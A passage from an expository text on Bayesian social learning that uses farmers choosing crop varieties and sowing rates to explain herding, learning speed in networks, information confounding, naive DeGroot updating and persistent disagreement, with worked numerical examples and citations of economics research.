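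A Bayesian cannot expect their own belief to rise or fall on average. Since the outsider's probability also stays between 0 and 1, it must eventually settle. It cannot settle strictly between 0 and 1, because the next choice would still move it, so it approaches 0 or 1. The chance that it approaches certainty in a falsehood is zero, because a Bayesian who gives something a probability of 99 percent is wrong only once in a hundred such cases.

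A single rejection can outweigh a long run of adoptions. Let σ = 1, so that a farmer relying only on their own trial would be right 84 percent of the time. After ten adoptions in a row, the outsider gives the new variety a probability of 98.9 percent. If the eleventh farmer rejects it, that probability falls to 33 percent. The outsider should now favour the old variety because the eleventh farmer chose it after seeing everything the outsider had seen and running a trial as well.

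This works because everyone wants the same thing. Suppose instead that the new variety suits clay soils if θ = +1 and sandy soils if θ = −1, half of the farmers have each soil, and onlookers cannot tell which. Half of the farmers adopt in either state, so the public belief never moves, although every farmer makes good use of a trial. Smith and Sørensen (2000) call outcomes of this kind "confounded learning" and describe them as a robust possibility when preferences differ. Beliefs can converge to a point where further choices no longer favour either state and each type of person keeps splitting between the two options.

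### How slowly choices reveal the answer

Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning*, worked out how fast ℓ grows with normal signals when everyone wants to match the state. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A farmer adopts with probability Φ(σℓ/2 + 1/σ) if the new variety is better and Φ(σℓ/2 − 1/σ) if it is worse. When the outsider sees an adoption, ℓ therefore becomes

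ℓ + log[Φ(σℓ/2 + 1/σ) / Φ(σℓ/2 − 1/σ)]

The table follows an unbroken run of adoptions with σ = 1. The last column gives the average value of ℓ if everyone could see the trials themselves and the new variety were better.

| Adoptions in a row | ℓ | Outsider's probability that the new variety is worse | Chance that the next farmer rejects it if it is worse | Average ℓ with visible trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
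| 1 | 1.67 | 16% | 57% | 2 |
| 10 | 4.49 | 1.1% | 11% | 20 |
| 100 | 6.79 | 0.11% | 0.8% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 8.45 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 2,000 |

A thousand unanimous choices provide about as much evidence as four average trials.

Once ℓ is large, almost every farmer adopts if the new variety is better. The evidence in another adoption is then roughly the chance that the farmer would have rejected the variety if it were worse. That chance is the tail of a normal distribution, which shrinks roughly like exp(−σ²ℓ²/8), so it takes about exp(σ²ℓ²/8) farmers to raise ℓ by a further unit. Setting this equal to t and solving for ℓ gives the long-run growth rate that Hann-Caruthers and colleagues prove:

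ℓ ≈ (2√2/σ) × √(log t)

With visible trials, ℓ grows in proportion to t, but with visible choices, doubling ℓ requires raising the number of farmers to the fourth power, for instance from 100 to 100 million. The formula is accurate only for very long runs. At t = 1,000 it gives 7.4, compared with 8.45 in the table.

Because ℓ grows slowly, wrong runs can last a very long time. If the new variety is worse, the chance that the first 10 farmers all adopt it is about 1 in 110. The chance is about 1 in 1,100 for the first 100 farmers and about 1 in 6,000 for the first 1,000. The average length of the opening wrong run is the sum of these chances over every possible length. The sum is infinite because the chance for the first t farmers falls more slowly than 1/t. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues prove that the expected time until mistakes stop is also infinite, even though they are certain to stop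 eventually.

The hundredth farmer has at least a 9 in 10,000 chance of choosing wrongly. If that farmer could see all hundred trials, the chance would be less than 1 in 10²³.

How slowly people learn depends on how rare strong signals are. For every signal distribution, ℓ grows more slowly than t, but Hann-Caruthers and colleagues show that its growth can be arbitrarily close to proportional to t if strong signals are common enough. They also show that for every distribution the number of switches between the options is unlikely to be large, so prolonged error must come from a few long runs of wrong choices. If the probability of very strong evidence falls only like a power of its strength, someone soon breaks such a run, and the expected time until mistakes stop is finite.

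### What a planner could do

Dinah Rosenberg and Nicolas Vieille (2019) call learning efficient if the expected number of wrong choices is finite. Let F(x) be the probability that a farmer's own trial, taken alone, would lead the farmer to give the new variety a probability below x of being better. They showed that learning is efficient exactly when the integral of 1/F(x) from 0 to 1 is finite. Roughly, 1/F(x) is the average number of farmers before one has evidence strong enough to overturn a mistaken public belief. If F(x) behaves like x^α near zero, learning is efficient only when α is below 1. For normal signals, F(x) shrinks faster than any power of x, so learning is inefficient.

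In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) ask whether a planner who sees every choice could fix this. The planner decides what to tell each farmer about earlier choices and can offer a payment for choosing one of the varieties. Choosing the right variety is worth 1 to a farmer, so a payment of 1 or more would make the trial irrelevant to the farmer's choice.

Withholding information about earlier choices can make a wrong herd a little less likely. In one example, very few people have conclusive evidence and everyone else has a signal that is right two times in three. If everyone sees the full record, they all copy the first person until someone with conclusive evidence chooses differently, so the herd starts out wrong about one time in three. If the planner hides the first choice from the second person, the third person sees two independent choices, and the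 chance of a wrong herd falls to about 7/27.

But when α is 1 or more, no disclosure policy makes the expected number of mistakes finite. Precise information makes a farmer's choice less revealing, as it did with sowing rates, and vague information leads to more mistakes. Payments on a limited budget do not solve the problem either. The planner would have to subsidize the unpopular variety to make farmers take their own trials into account. Each farmer who chose the popular variety anyway would strengthen the herd, so the next subsidy would have to be larger. Brandl and colleagues prove that the planner must offer payments arbitrarily close to 1 to infinitely many people.

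However, the planner's expected total spending can be as small as the planner likes, even though the total subsidy offered is infinite. The subsidies apply only when the public belief is extreme, and very few farmers then choose the unpopular variety.

A planner who could dictate how much weight farmers gave their own trials would not need any money. Brandl and colleagues cite work by Itai Arieli and others showing that people who slightly underrate each other's evidence give enough weight to their own without being told to.

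These theorems assume that F(x) behaves like a power of x near zero, which rules out normal signals. Brandl and colleagues conjecture that the negative result also holds when strong signals are rarer, which would include the case of normal signals. They do not conjecture the same for the result on cheap subsidies.

### People who choose again and again

A farmer who chooses every year has more chances to correct a mistake. In *Rational Groupthink*, Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014) study a group in which each person gets a new signal every period, chooses between the options, and then sees everyone else's choice. Their main example uses normal signals. They assume that people choose whatever looks best for the current period and never experiment to get information from others.

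Each farmer eventually learns the truth from their own trials, so the question is how fast mistakes become rare. For one farmer alone, the chance of a wrong choice after t seasons shrinks roughly like exp(−rt), where r = 1/(2σ²). If n farmers share their trial results, the rate is nr. Harel and colleagues prove that if the farmers see each other's choices but not each other's results, the rate is at most 4r, however many farmers there are. So in a group of any size, a farmer who learns from the others' choices is eventually more likely to be wrong than one of four farmers who share their results.

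The limit comes from the chance that everyone starts out wrong and stays wrong. Take σ = 1, and suppose the new variety is better but all n farmers have chosen the old one every season. A farmer's own trials add 2 per season on average to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the new variety. The farmer switches only when this private evidence exceeds a threshold that grows like qt in the long run.

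The chance that a farmer's private evidence is still below the threshold after t seasons is about exp(−(2 − q)²t/8). If the old variety were better, a farmer would have a good chance of never switching. Each neighbour's persistence is therefore evidence for the old variety, worth about (2 − q)²t/8. The threshold must equal the total evidence from the n − 1 neighbours, so

q = (n − 1)(2 − q)²/8

The solution is q = 2(√n − 1)/(√n + 1). The chance that all n farmers are still wrong then shrinks at a rate of n(2 − q)²/8, which is 4n/(√n + 1)² times the rate for one farmer alone.

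| Farmers | Private evidence needed to switch, as a share of the average | Highest possible learning rate from choices (one farmer alone = 1) | Learning rate with shared trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 | 33% | 1.8 | 4 |
| 9 | 50% | 2.3 | 9 |
| 100 | 82% | 3.3 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 3.9 | 10,000 |

In larger groups, each person needs stronger private evidence to switch because more people seem to agree. When a wrong consensus lasts, the members' private evidence typically lies just below the threshold for switching, so it strongly favours the right choice. In a group of 100 farmers who wrongly keep the old variety, each farmer's own trials raise the odds for the new variety about fivefold every season, and the other 99 farmers' persistence lowers them by the same factor. Harel and colleagues call this rational groupthink. Every member reasons correctly and has strong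 private evidence against the group's choice. A farmer working alone, in contrast, keeps choosing wrongly only if their own trials are misleading.

These are long-run rates, and a large group can do well early on. If the quality of each trial is fixed, a large enough group is almost certain to be right from the second season, because the first season's choices are independent votes. Harel and colleagues therefore also consider groups whose combined information stays the same as they grow. Each of n people has a signal with variance n, so each season's signals together are worth one signal with variance 1. For any fixed number of seasons, everyone will almost certainly follow the first season's majority if n is large enough. That majority is right about 79 percent of the time. If people shared their signals, the group would be right 98 percent of the time by the fourth season.

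### Networks and other strategies

Harel and colleagues assume that everyone sees everyone else's choices and thinks only about the current season. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2023) allows people to care about the future and to see only their neighbours' choices, as long as information can travel from anyone to anyone else. The learning rate still has an upper limit that does not depend on the network's size or shape.

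Anyone can copy a neighbour's last choice, so nobody's long-run learning rate can be lower than a neighbour's, and everyone on the network learns at the same rate. That rate cannot be so high that the evidence in people's choices grows faster than anyone's private evidence could. If it were, everyone would stop using their own signals, and their choices would contain no new information to sustain that growth.

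The argument requires signals to have a maximum strength, so it does not cover normally distributed signals. For signals that are right nine times in ten, it shows that a thousand people on any such network learn no faster than ten people who share their signals with each other. Huang and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit holds for unbounded signals, with the average evidence in a signal replacing the maximum.

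Some people can learn faster than the limit if information travels only one way. If one central farmer sees everyone else and the others see nobody, the others' choices are independent, so the central farmer's learning rate grows in proportion to their number. Huang and colleagues prove that in every network at least one person remains subject to the limit.

*The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) shows that self-interest is not the cause. Even if a planner designed everyone's strategy, the slowest learner's rate could not exceed the average log-likelihood ratio of one signal in favour of the truth. For mistakes to be very rare when the old variety is better, farmers must stick with it whenever all their neighbours do, even when their own trials favour the new one. But if they are that reluctant to switch, there is some chance that they will all stick with the old variety forever when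 the new one is better.

Brandl assumes signals of bounded strength, which excludes normal ones. For normal signals, the same average is 2/σ², or 4r, which equals the limit that Harel and colleagues prove for people who think only about the current season. For two-valued signals that are right three times in four, Brandl's limit is 0.549, and one person alone learns at a rate of 0.144. Four people who share such signals learn at a rate of 0.576, and therefore faster than the slowest learner in any network.

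A planner can get close to this limit in a large group where everyone sees everyone else's choices. The planner has each person follow their own signals when these are decisive and otherwise follow the previous period's majority. Most people's signals are decisive in most periods, so the majority is nearly always right. Rational people would abandon this rule, because each could do better by always following the majority. Brandl notes that nobody has found a network on which self-interested people provably learn faster in the long run than one person alone.

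The limit also depends on each state having only one best option. If farmers could sow the better variety equally well in the north or the south field, they could use their choice of field to signal their trial results without reducing their harvest. They would then learn as fast as if they had shared the results directly.

### Unequal precision and the order of choices

In the earlier case, where farmers each choose once and have normal trials, the update for ℓ still works with the chooser's own σ if everyone knows how precise each trial is. The table shows how the eleventh farmer's choice changes the outsider's probability that the new variety is better. The first ten farmers all had trials with a precision of 1 and adopted the new variety, which put the probability at 98.9 percent.

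| Precision of the eleventh farmer's trial | After an adoption | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 98.9% | 45% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 33% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 9% |

The least precise farmer's agreement adds almost no information, because that farmer would almost always have copied the others. If any one of the three dissents, the old variety becomes the better choice.

The order in which people choose also matters. Suppose A has a trial with a precision of 4 and B has one with a precision of 1. If A chooses first, A is wrong 2.3 percent of the time, and B, who sees A's choice, is wrong 2.0 percent of the time. If B chooses first, B is wrong 15.9 percent of the time and A only 1.6 percent. Someone who saw both trials would be wrong 1.3 percent of the time. Putting the better-informed person first reduces the total number of mistakes but makes the last person more likely to be wrong.

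If people can decide when to act, the best informed may go first. In a 1997 model by the economist Jianbo Zhang, people lose something by waiting, and each privately knows the precision of their own two-valued signal. The person with the most precise signal has the least to learn from others and moves first, and the rest immediately copy. Suppose one farmer's signal is right 90 percent of the time and four others' are right 80 percent of the time. None of the four has a signal strong enough to outweigh the leader's, so they all copy the leader, and all five are right 90 percent of the time. If they pooled their signals, they would be right 96 percent of the time.

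Waiting can also prevent anyone from acting. Vives describes a model by Douglas Gale in which two people each have a signal drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and an investment pays the sum of the signals. People with signals above some threshold invest at once, and the others wait to see whether anyone does. If each period's delay reduces the payoff by a tenth, the threshold is about 0.3. Two people with signals of 0.2 therefore both wait, each takes the other's delay as bad news, and neither ever invests, although the investment would have paid 0.4.

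The outcome is better when people can report exact figures. In a model by Faruk Gul and Russell Lundholm, which Vives also describes, two people with uniformly distributed signals try to predict the sum of the signals, and they lose more by waiting when the sum is larger. The person with the higher signal predicts first. This prediction reveals that person's signal, so the other can work out the sum exactly. The first person also learns something from the other's silence.

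Steven Callander and Johannes Hörner studied people who differ in how much they know and who see how many others chose each option, but not the order of those choices. They showed that it can then be better to follow the minority. Their model, like Zhang's, does not use normal signals.

Suppose one farmer in ten knows which variety is better, and the rest know nothing and copy the more popular choice, or toss a coin if there is a tie. After three farmers have chosen, a fourth sees that two picked one variety and one picked the other. The choices can differ only if the first farmer guessed wrong and a knowledgeable farmer later chose the other variety.

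There are three ways to reach this two-to-one split. The second farmer may have copied the first farmer's mistake before a knowledgeable third farmer corrected it. The second farmer may have corrected it, after which the third saw a tie, tossed a coin and chose the wrong variety. In both cases the minority is right. The majority is right only if the second farmer corrected the mistake and the third picked the same variety, through knowledge or luck. The probabilities of these three cases are in the ratio 90 to 45 to 55, so the minority is right 71 percent of the time. If the fourth farmer had seen the order of the choices, they would know which variety was right, because the first person to disagree with an earlier choice must have known the answer.

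## Seeing only some of the others

A farmer who sees every earlier sowing rate exactly, and in order, can work out the trial result behind each one. Most people see only some of the others' choices. Two people an observer watches may both have learned from a third whose choice the observer never saw, so their estimates share that person's error. Even an observer who knows this has happened may be unable to remove the error.

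### One hidden source

Four farmers choose sowing rates, once each. The prior is flat and every trial has a precision of 1. Farmer 1 sows at the rate that their own trial suggests, s_1. Farmers 2 and 3 both see farmer 1's rate but not each other's, so they sow at

x_2 = (s_1 + s_2)/2 and x_3 = (s_1 + s_3)/2

Farmer 4 runs a trial too and sees the rates of farmers 2 and 3, but not farmer 1's.

Seeing farmer 1's rate as well would give farmer 4 all four signals. Doubling x_2 and x_3 gives s_1 + s_2 and s_1 + s_3. Adding these and subtracting s_1 once leaves each of the first three trials counted once, and farmer 4 already has s_4. The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin call the negative weight on farmer 1's choice *anti-imitation*.

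Without s_1, farmer 4 has to compromise. Giving s_1 + s_2 and s_1 + s_3 a weight of 1 each would count farmer 1's trial twice. A weight of one half would count it once but would waste half of the other two trials. To find the best weight, note that the errors in x_2 and x_3 each have a variance of 1/2 and share half of farmer 1's error, which gives them a covariance of 1/4 and a noise correlation of 0.5. Their average has a variance of 3/8, and so a precision of 8/3. Multiplying the average by this precision gives

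(8/3) × (x_2 + x_3)/2 = (2/3)(s_1 + s_2) + (2/3)(s_1 + s_3)

The best weight on each is therefore 2/3. Farmer 1's trial gets a weight of 4/3, the trials of farmers 2 and 3 get 2/3 each, and farmer 4's own trial gets 1. The total precision is 8/3 + 1 = 11/3, so farmer 4 is as well informed as someone with about 3.67 independent signals, not 4.

Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*, call this problem information confounding. The loss is a third of a signal with two intermediaries, and it grows quickly with their number. Suppose 100 farmers see farmer 1's rate, and a last farmer sees only the rates of those 100. The average of the 100 rates is close to (s_1 + θ)/2. It contains half of farmer 1's error however many rates are averaged, so its precision cannot exceed 4. Including their own trial, the last farmer has 4.96 signals' worth of information.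 If farmer 1 had never sown, the 100 farmers would have relied only on their own trials, and the last farmer would have had 101 signals.

### Learning in generations

Dasaratha and He study how much information survives when this happens over and over. As in the choice between wheat varieties, their model has two equally likely states, and each person has a normal signal. Each person in turn reports a probability rather than picking one of two options, so every report fully reveals a belief. Log-likelihood ratios then add up just as precision-weighted estimates do, and they note that examples like those above come out the same whether the state has two values or is normally distributed.

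They prove that on any network a rational person's belief has exactly the distribution it would have if that person had seen only some number r of independent signals. The number r need not be whole, and it depends only on who sees whom, not on how precise the signals are. For the i-th person to act, this number, r_i, is at most i, because only i signals exist by then. The limit of r_i/i as i grows is the network's *aggregative efficiency*, the share of all signals that eventually reaches people's beliefs. It equals 1 if everyone sees at least the person who acted immediately before them, because that person's choice already combines their own signal with all earlier ones.

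Now suppose that K farmers sow in each round, and that each sees all K rates from the previous round and none from earlier ones. Farmers in the same round have seen the same rates, so they share an estimate m, with some precision R, before looking at their own trials. Farmer j sows at

x_j = (Rm + s_j)/(R + 1)

In the next round, farmers average these K rates. The errors in the K trials partly cancel, but the error in m does not. The average has a precision of

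(R + 1)²/(R + 1/K)

which is higher than R by

[(2 − 1/K)R + 1]/(R + 1/K)

As R grows, the gain per round approaches 2 − 1/K. If K is unlimited, the trial errors vanish, but the average still contains the fraction R/(R + 1) of the error in m, so the precision rises only from R to R + 2 + 1/R.

| Farmers per round | Signals behind a choice in round 10 | Signals available by then | Long-run gain per round |
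|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 26.6 | 91 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 117 | 901 | 1.99 |

With 100 farmers per round, the second round has 101 signals' worth of information, because the first round's choices are independent. The next eight rounds together add only 16.

Dasaratha and He prove that from the third generation on, each generation adds at most three signals' worth of information, whatever its size, and in the long run less than two. The formula above gives a slightly tighter bound, with each generation adding less than two from the third on. Larger generations bring in more signals without adding much to what people know, so aggregative efficiency falls toward zero as K rises.

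Letting people see fewer predecessors does not help much. Dasaratha and He consider networks in which everyone sees d members of the previous generation and any two people in the same generation have c of these in common. The long-run gain per generation is

1 + (d² − d)/(d² − d + c)

In the long run, the information each generation adds rises with the number of predecessors each person observes (d) and falls with the number any two people observe in common (c), but it is always equivalent to fewer than two private signals. With three people per generation, for example, it equals 5/3 signals whether each person sees all three predecessors (d = 3, c = 3) or a different pair of them (d = 2, c = 1). Even if two people have few neighbours in common, those neighbours' estimates depend on the same ancestors several generations back, and after enough generations everybody gives those ancestors nearly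 the same weights.

Seeing further back does not solve the problem either. If people see the last two generations, the third generation can recover every signal so far. But its choices then reflect what it learned from the first generation, which the fourth generation cannot see. With K = 10 people per generation, seeing two generations back raises the long-run gain from 1.9 to 2.75 signals. The gain cannot exceed 4 − 4/K, or 3.6 here, for any fixed number of generations that people can see.

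The proofs require the network to be somewhat regular. In simulations with 100 people per generation, each with between 2 and 16 randomly chosen neighbours, Dasaratha and He found that nobody gained more than two signals in any generation from the 43rd on. It is still unknown whether some irregular network lets every member of each generation gain more than two. Their results also assume that everyone knows exactly who sees whom.

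They computed r for Facebook friendship networks at 100 colleges, some with more than 20,000 students. The share of signals that reached people's beliefs ranged from 26 to 75 percent, and much of the difference between colleges came from how often a student's friends were also friends with each other. Because the learning was simulated, these figures measure how much confounding such networks allow, not how well students learn from one another.

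Lost signals matter less when each signal is precise. If a single signal is nearly decisive, the first few people are already close to the truth, so later people lose little. Dasaratha and He show that a network with higher aggregative efficiency gives higher total welfare when signals are imprecise enough and later people's welfare has enough weight.

### Uncovering the hidden source

One extra observation per person can recover most of the lost information. Suppose each new farmer sees all the previous round's sowing rates and also learns the trial result of one of those farmers, a mentor. From the mentor's rate and trial result, the newcomer can solve for m, the estimate that everyone in the previous round shared before using their own trial results. Subtracting m from the other rates reveals the other farmers' trial results. Dasaratha and He show that with such mentors the i-th person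 has more than i − K signals, so aggregative efficiency rises to 1. The mentor could also just tell the newcomer m, with the same effect.

An organization can also keep the sources separate. Suppose ten workers per generation pass on what they know, and an executive in each generation sees the choices of all the previous generation's workers.

| How the ten workers are grouped | Worker's long-run gain per generation | Executive's gain |
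|---|---|---|
| One group of ten | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Five pairs | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Ten people working alone | 1 | 10 |

Workers learn only from predecessors in their own group, so separate groups make independent errors and the executive can add their evidence together. However, the workers learn more slowly. If the organization values the executive's gain between one and two times as much as one worker's, pairs are best. Above two times, isolating everyone is best.

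Differences in precision can also solve this problem, without extra communication. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2018), in *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, describe a source with an imperfect reading of the state, media outlets that hear the source and have their own readings, and a public that hears only the outlets. If the outlets are equally precise, this is the same as the case of farmer 1 and the 100 farmers, and the source's error remains in every average.

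Suppose instead that 50 of the 100 farmers have trials with a precision of 4 and the other 50 have a precision of 1. The first group gives farmer 1's reading a weight of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.5. The two groups' average estimates are therefore different mixtures of θ and s_1, and the last farmer can use them to solve for θ, as in the earlier example where half of a group carried twice as much of a shared scale's error. The solution is only approximate because the trial errors of 100 people do not cancel perfectly. With the best weights, the two averages together are worth 97 signals, compared with 4 when everyone had a precision of 1.

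### When the state keeps moving

Confounding only slows learning when the state is fixed. If the state keeps changing, old information in other people's estimates causes errors that waiting does not remove. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2023) show this in *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State*, using a version of the media example where the source is always right but its news reaches the public late.

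Let the state be the price of wheat, which changes each day by a normal amount with mean zero and variance 1. The source announces the exact price every day, but the outlets hear it a day late. On Tuesday, an outlet knows Monday's price, which is a signal of Tuesday's price with precision 1, and has its own noisy reading of Tuesday's price. If that reading has precision p, the outlet gives it a weight of p/(1 + p) and gives Monday's price a weight of 1/(1 + p). On Wednesday, the public sees only Tuesday's reports, so at best it can recover Tuesday's price exactly.

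If Monday's price was 200 and Tuesday's was 202, outlets with a precision of 4 report 0.8 × 202 + 0.2 × 200 = 201.6 on average. The public cannot separate the two prices in this average, so its best estimate of Tuesday's price is 201.6. The variance of its error is at least 0.04, however many outlets it follows.

Now let half of the outlets have a precision of only 1, so that they give their own readings a weight of one half. Their reports average 201. Someone who knows both weights can write

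Tuesday's price = (5/3) × 201.6 − (2/3) × 201 = 202

The negative weight on the less precise group removes Monday's price, but it also enlarges the outlets' individual errors. With the best weights, replacing half of the precise outlets with imprecise ones therefore makes the public better off only when there are at least 16 outlets. With 100 outlets, the mixture gives an error variance of about 0.010, compared with 0.042 if all the outlets are precise. A public that simply averaged all the reports would estimate 201.3 and would be worse off with the mixture than with only precise outlets.

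In the general model, which has no special source, everyone on a network gets a new signal of the state each period and sees their neighbours' estimates from the period before. The state follows θ_t = φθ_{t−1} + ν_t, where φ measures how persistent the state is and ν_t is a new normal shock with variance 1. People want to learn the previous state exactly from their neighbours, but whatever strategies people use, the error variance for someone with d neighbours can shrink no faster than 1/d.

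Dasaratha and colleagues prove that groups come close to this under two conditions. Each person's neighbours must include many people with each of at least two different precisions, and people must understand how their neighbours' errors are correlated and weight those neighbours accordingly. In a large class of random networks with n people, there is then almost always an equilibrium in which everyone's error about the previous state shrinks like 1/n. People need not know the whole network, only the variances and correlations of their own neighbours' errors, which they could estimate from past records.

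The result fails if everyone's signals are equally precise. When everyone sees everyone else, each neighbour then mixes new and old information in the same proportion, and the error never falls below a fixed amount. Differences in people's positions on the network only partly make up for this, because no network with equal precisions lets nearly everyone reach the 1/n rate. Dasaratha and colleagues also find that making one person's signal worse can make everyone better off. Someone with a useless signal can only repeat what the group believed in the previous period, and everyone else can subtract that old belief from the other estimates they see.

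Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, in *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State Online Appendix*, checked how much of this holds in networks of realistic size. They took the social networks of 43 villages in India, with 212 people and 19 links per person on average, and computed the equilibrium with φ = 0.9. When all signals had a variance of 2, the average error variance about the previous state was 0.555. They then gave half of the villagers a variance of 1.5 and the other half a variance of 3, which leaves the average precision unchanged, and the average error variance fell to 0.470. This drop of 0.085 is 6.5 times the standard deviation between villages with equal signals (0.013), so the mixture of precisions mattered much more than the shape of the network.

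The improvement is still modest. Most of a villager's uncertainty about today's state comes from today's shock, which no neighbour could have reported. For someone with a signal variance of 2, lowering the error about the previous state from 0.555 to 0.470 reduces the expected squared error about the current state only from 0.84 to 0.82. Only the social links come from data; the precisions are assumed, and small differences between them had almost no effect.

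In the same model, Dasaratha and colleagues measure a person's influence by the total weight that other people's later estimates give to that person's signal. In simulations with 40 people who had five neighbours each, people whose signals were twice as precise as the others' (variances of 1 and 2) had about 6.3 times as much influence. Having twice as many neighbours roughly doubled a person's influence. A more precise signal makes a person's estimate more accurate and more up to date, because that person relies more on new evidence. More neighbours also make the estimate more accurate, but they do so by adding older information that others already have. If the gap in precision is large enough, the less precise people have negative influence, meaning that a higher signal from them lowers everyone else's estimates.

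### Fixed weights and double counting

All of this requires people to track who learned from whom. A much simpler rule, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who proposed it in 1974, is to replace one's estimate in every round with a weighted average of one's neighbours' estimates, always with the same weights:

x_i(t + 1) = the sum over j of W_ij x_j(t)

The weights W_ij in each person's average add up to one, and people may include their own estimate. This is *rule-of-thumb updating*, because the weights do not depend on what the neighbours have heard in the meantime.

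DeMarzo and colleagues gave the rule a rationale. With normal signals and a flat prior, weighting neighbours by their precision is exactly right in the first round, when everyone reports only their own signal. The agents in their model keep using the first round's weights forever, so a repeated message keeps persuading them, an effect called persuasion bias.

In the line of three agronomists, L now averages M's 1.2 with the earlier 1.5 and says 1.35. The three estimates eventually converge to 1.17 rather than the pooled estimate of 1.2, because M is in the middle and M's reading gets a weight of 3/7, while the other two get 2/7 each. In general, if signals are equally precise and all links go both ways, the final weight on each person's reading is proportional to the number of people they listen to, including themselves. A person's influence therefore depends on their connections as well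 as their accuracy.

DeMarzo and colleagues also derived the prediction that people's opinions on many issues line up along a single left-right spectrum. This happens because every round shrinks the differences between people, but some patterns of difference shrink more slowly than others. In the line of three, the gap between L and R halves in each round, while M's distance from their midpoint shrinks to a sixth of what it was. After a few rounds, L and R are therefore on opposite sides of M on nearly every issue, whatever the three believed at first.

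In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, everyone speaks at once, so no one has the advantage of speaking early. Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, study people who act in turn and make a related mistake. Each person treats every earlier choice as if it rested only on the chooser's private signal, and so counts evidence shared by several predecessors once for each of them. The table applies this to the four farmers. The last column supposes that farmer 1's trial shows 3 and the other trials all show 0, which makes the pooled estimate 0.75.

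| What farmer 4 sees and does | Precision farmer 4 believes in | Actual precision | Farmer 4's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees farmers 1, 2 and 3, Bayesian | 4 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Sees farmers 2 and 3, Bayesian | 3.67 | 3.67 | 1.09 |
| Sees farmers 2 and 3, naive | 5 | 3.57 | 1.20 |
| Sees farmers 1, 2 and 3, naive | 6 | 3 | 1.50 |

A naive farmer 4 who sees farmers 2 and 3 is only slightly less accurate than a Bayesian in the same position, but far too confident. Seeing farmer 1 as well would make a Bayesian more accurate but the naive farmer less accurate, because the naive farmer would count farmer 1's trial three times.

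When naive people in a longer sequence see all earlier choices, each person adds the log-likelihood ratios of everyone before them to that of their own signal. The first person's signal then always has half of the total weight, the second person's a quarter, and so on. However many people follow, the group ends up only as accurate as one person with three signals, while its confidence roughly doubles with each person. If a single signal is right 84 percent of the time, the whole population becomes certain of the wrong state about 4 percent of the time. If people counted each earlier choice at a quarter of its full weight, the group would be as accurate as one person with nine signals and would go wrong about once in 740 cases.

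Dasaratha and He prove that naive people are sure to learn the truth only if every individual's influence on later opinion becomes negligible. They measure that influence by counting the paths through which a choice reaches later people. Most common models of networks don't meet this condition. Denser links make a false consensus more likely, as do more links between two otherwise separate communities, because both create more paths that repeat early signals.

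### When simple rules are good enough

Simple rules can work well when the state is fixed. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that DeGroot updating converges to the truth in large networks as long as no one's signal has a large share of the weight in the final consensus. The consensus is a weighted average of independent signals, so its error variance is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by the variance of one signal. If all the weights shrink toward zero, so does the error. In a ring, where everyone has equally many neighbours, the consensus is exactly the pooled estimate. People reach it without knowing the network or remembering what they heard, both of which the exact Bayesian method requires.

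Unbalanced networks are the exception. Suppose that 100 people each talk only to one person at the centre, and everyone repeatedly averages the figures they hear with their own. The central person's signal gets about a third of the weight in the consensus, which is as precise as 8.5 independent signals out of a possible 101.

People who act in turn can avoid double counting by combining their own signal with only one predecessor's estimate. Each generation then adds one signal, compared with at most two for Bayesians who see the whole previous generation. With ten farmers per round, Bayesians have 26.6 signals' worth of information in round 10, while people who follow one predecessor have 10. Naive farmers who count all ten rates do well at first but never get beyond 12.2, so from round 13 they would do better by following one person.

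DeGroot's rule is also fragile because it doesn't pull estimates back toward people's original signals. Suppose two people with signal variances of 1 repeatedly average their estimates, and each hears the other with a new error of variance 0.1 in every round. These errors accumulate, so after 100 rounds the error variance of their shared estimate has risen from 0.5 to about 1.75, which is worse than either person's original signal. If each person instead gives a weight of 0.1 to their own original signal and 0.9 to the average in every round, the variance stays near 0.57.

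Banerjee and Compte (2020), in *Information Aggregation under (not so) Naive Learning*, let people choose a rule from a family that allows this kind of anchoring. When transmission is noisy, nobody chooses DeGroot's rule. All the nearly optimal rules keep enough weight on a person's own first opinion, which prevents full agreement but makes people's estimates more accurate.

The defence does not extend to a moving state. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that people's error about the previous state cannot vanish, however many neighbours they have, if they put only positive weights on their neighbours and do not rely almost entirely on their own signals. Every neighbour's estimate contains some older information, and positive weights cannot subtract it. The table gives the error variance about the previous state in a very large group where everyone sees everyone and φ = 0.9. The naive people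 in this group mistake their neighbours' estimates for bare signals.

| Signal variances | Bayesian | Naive |
|---|---|---|
| All 2 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Half 1.5, half 3 | 0 | 0.64 |

When signals are equally precise, Bayesians are no more able than the naive group to filter out old information, and have only a limited advantage. When signals have two levels of precision, Bayesians can filter it out entirely, while the naive group barely benefits from the difference in precision.

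## Why disagreement can last, and what peers should do about it

The Bayesians in these models share a prior, whether they see all of the others' choices or only some. By Aumann's theorem, they cannot hold different estimates that are common knowledge. The common prior also restricts disagreement while they are still exchanging estimates, because nobody can publicly predict whose estimate will end up higher.

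### Why nobody can predict the reply

Suppose A's four plots averaged 1, so A says 0.8. B will then reply (4 × 1 + s_B)/6, where s_B is the result from B's plot. An onlooker who has heard A expects s_B to be 0.8, and therefore expects B to reply 4.8/6 = 0.8. The actual reply will typically differ from this by about 0.18, and is equally likely to be higher or lower.

This does not depend on normal distributions. B knows everything the onlooker knows and has also seen B's own plot, and a Bayesian cannot expect further evidence to raise or lower an estimate on average.

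A is in the same position. Before speaking, A expects B's estimate to be lower than its own, but does not expect the gap to remain once B has heard A's figure.

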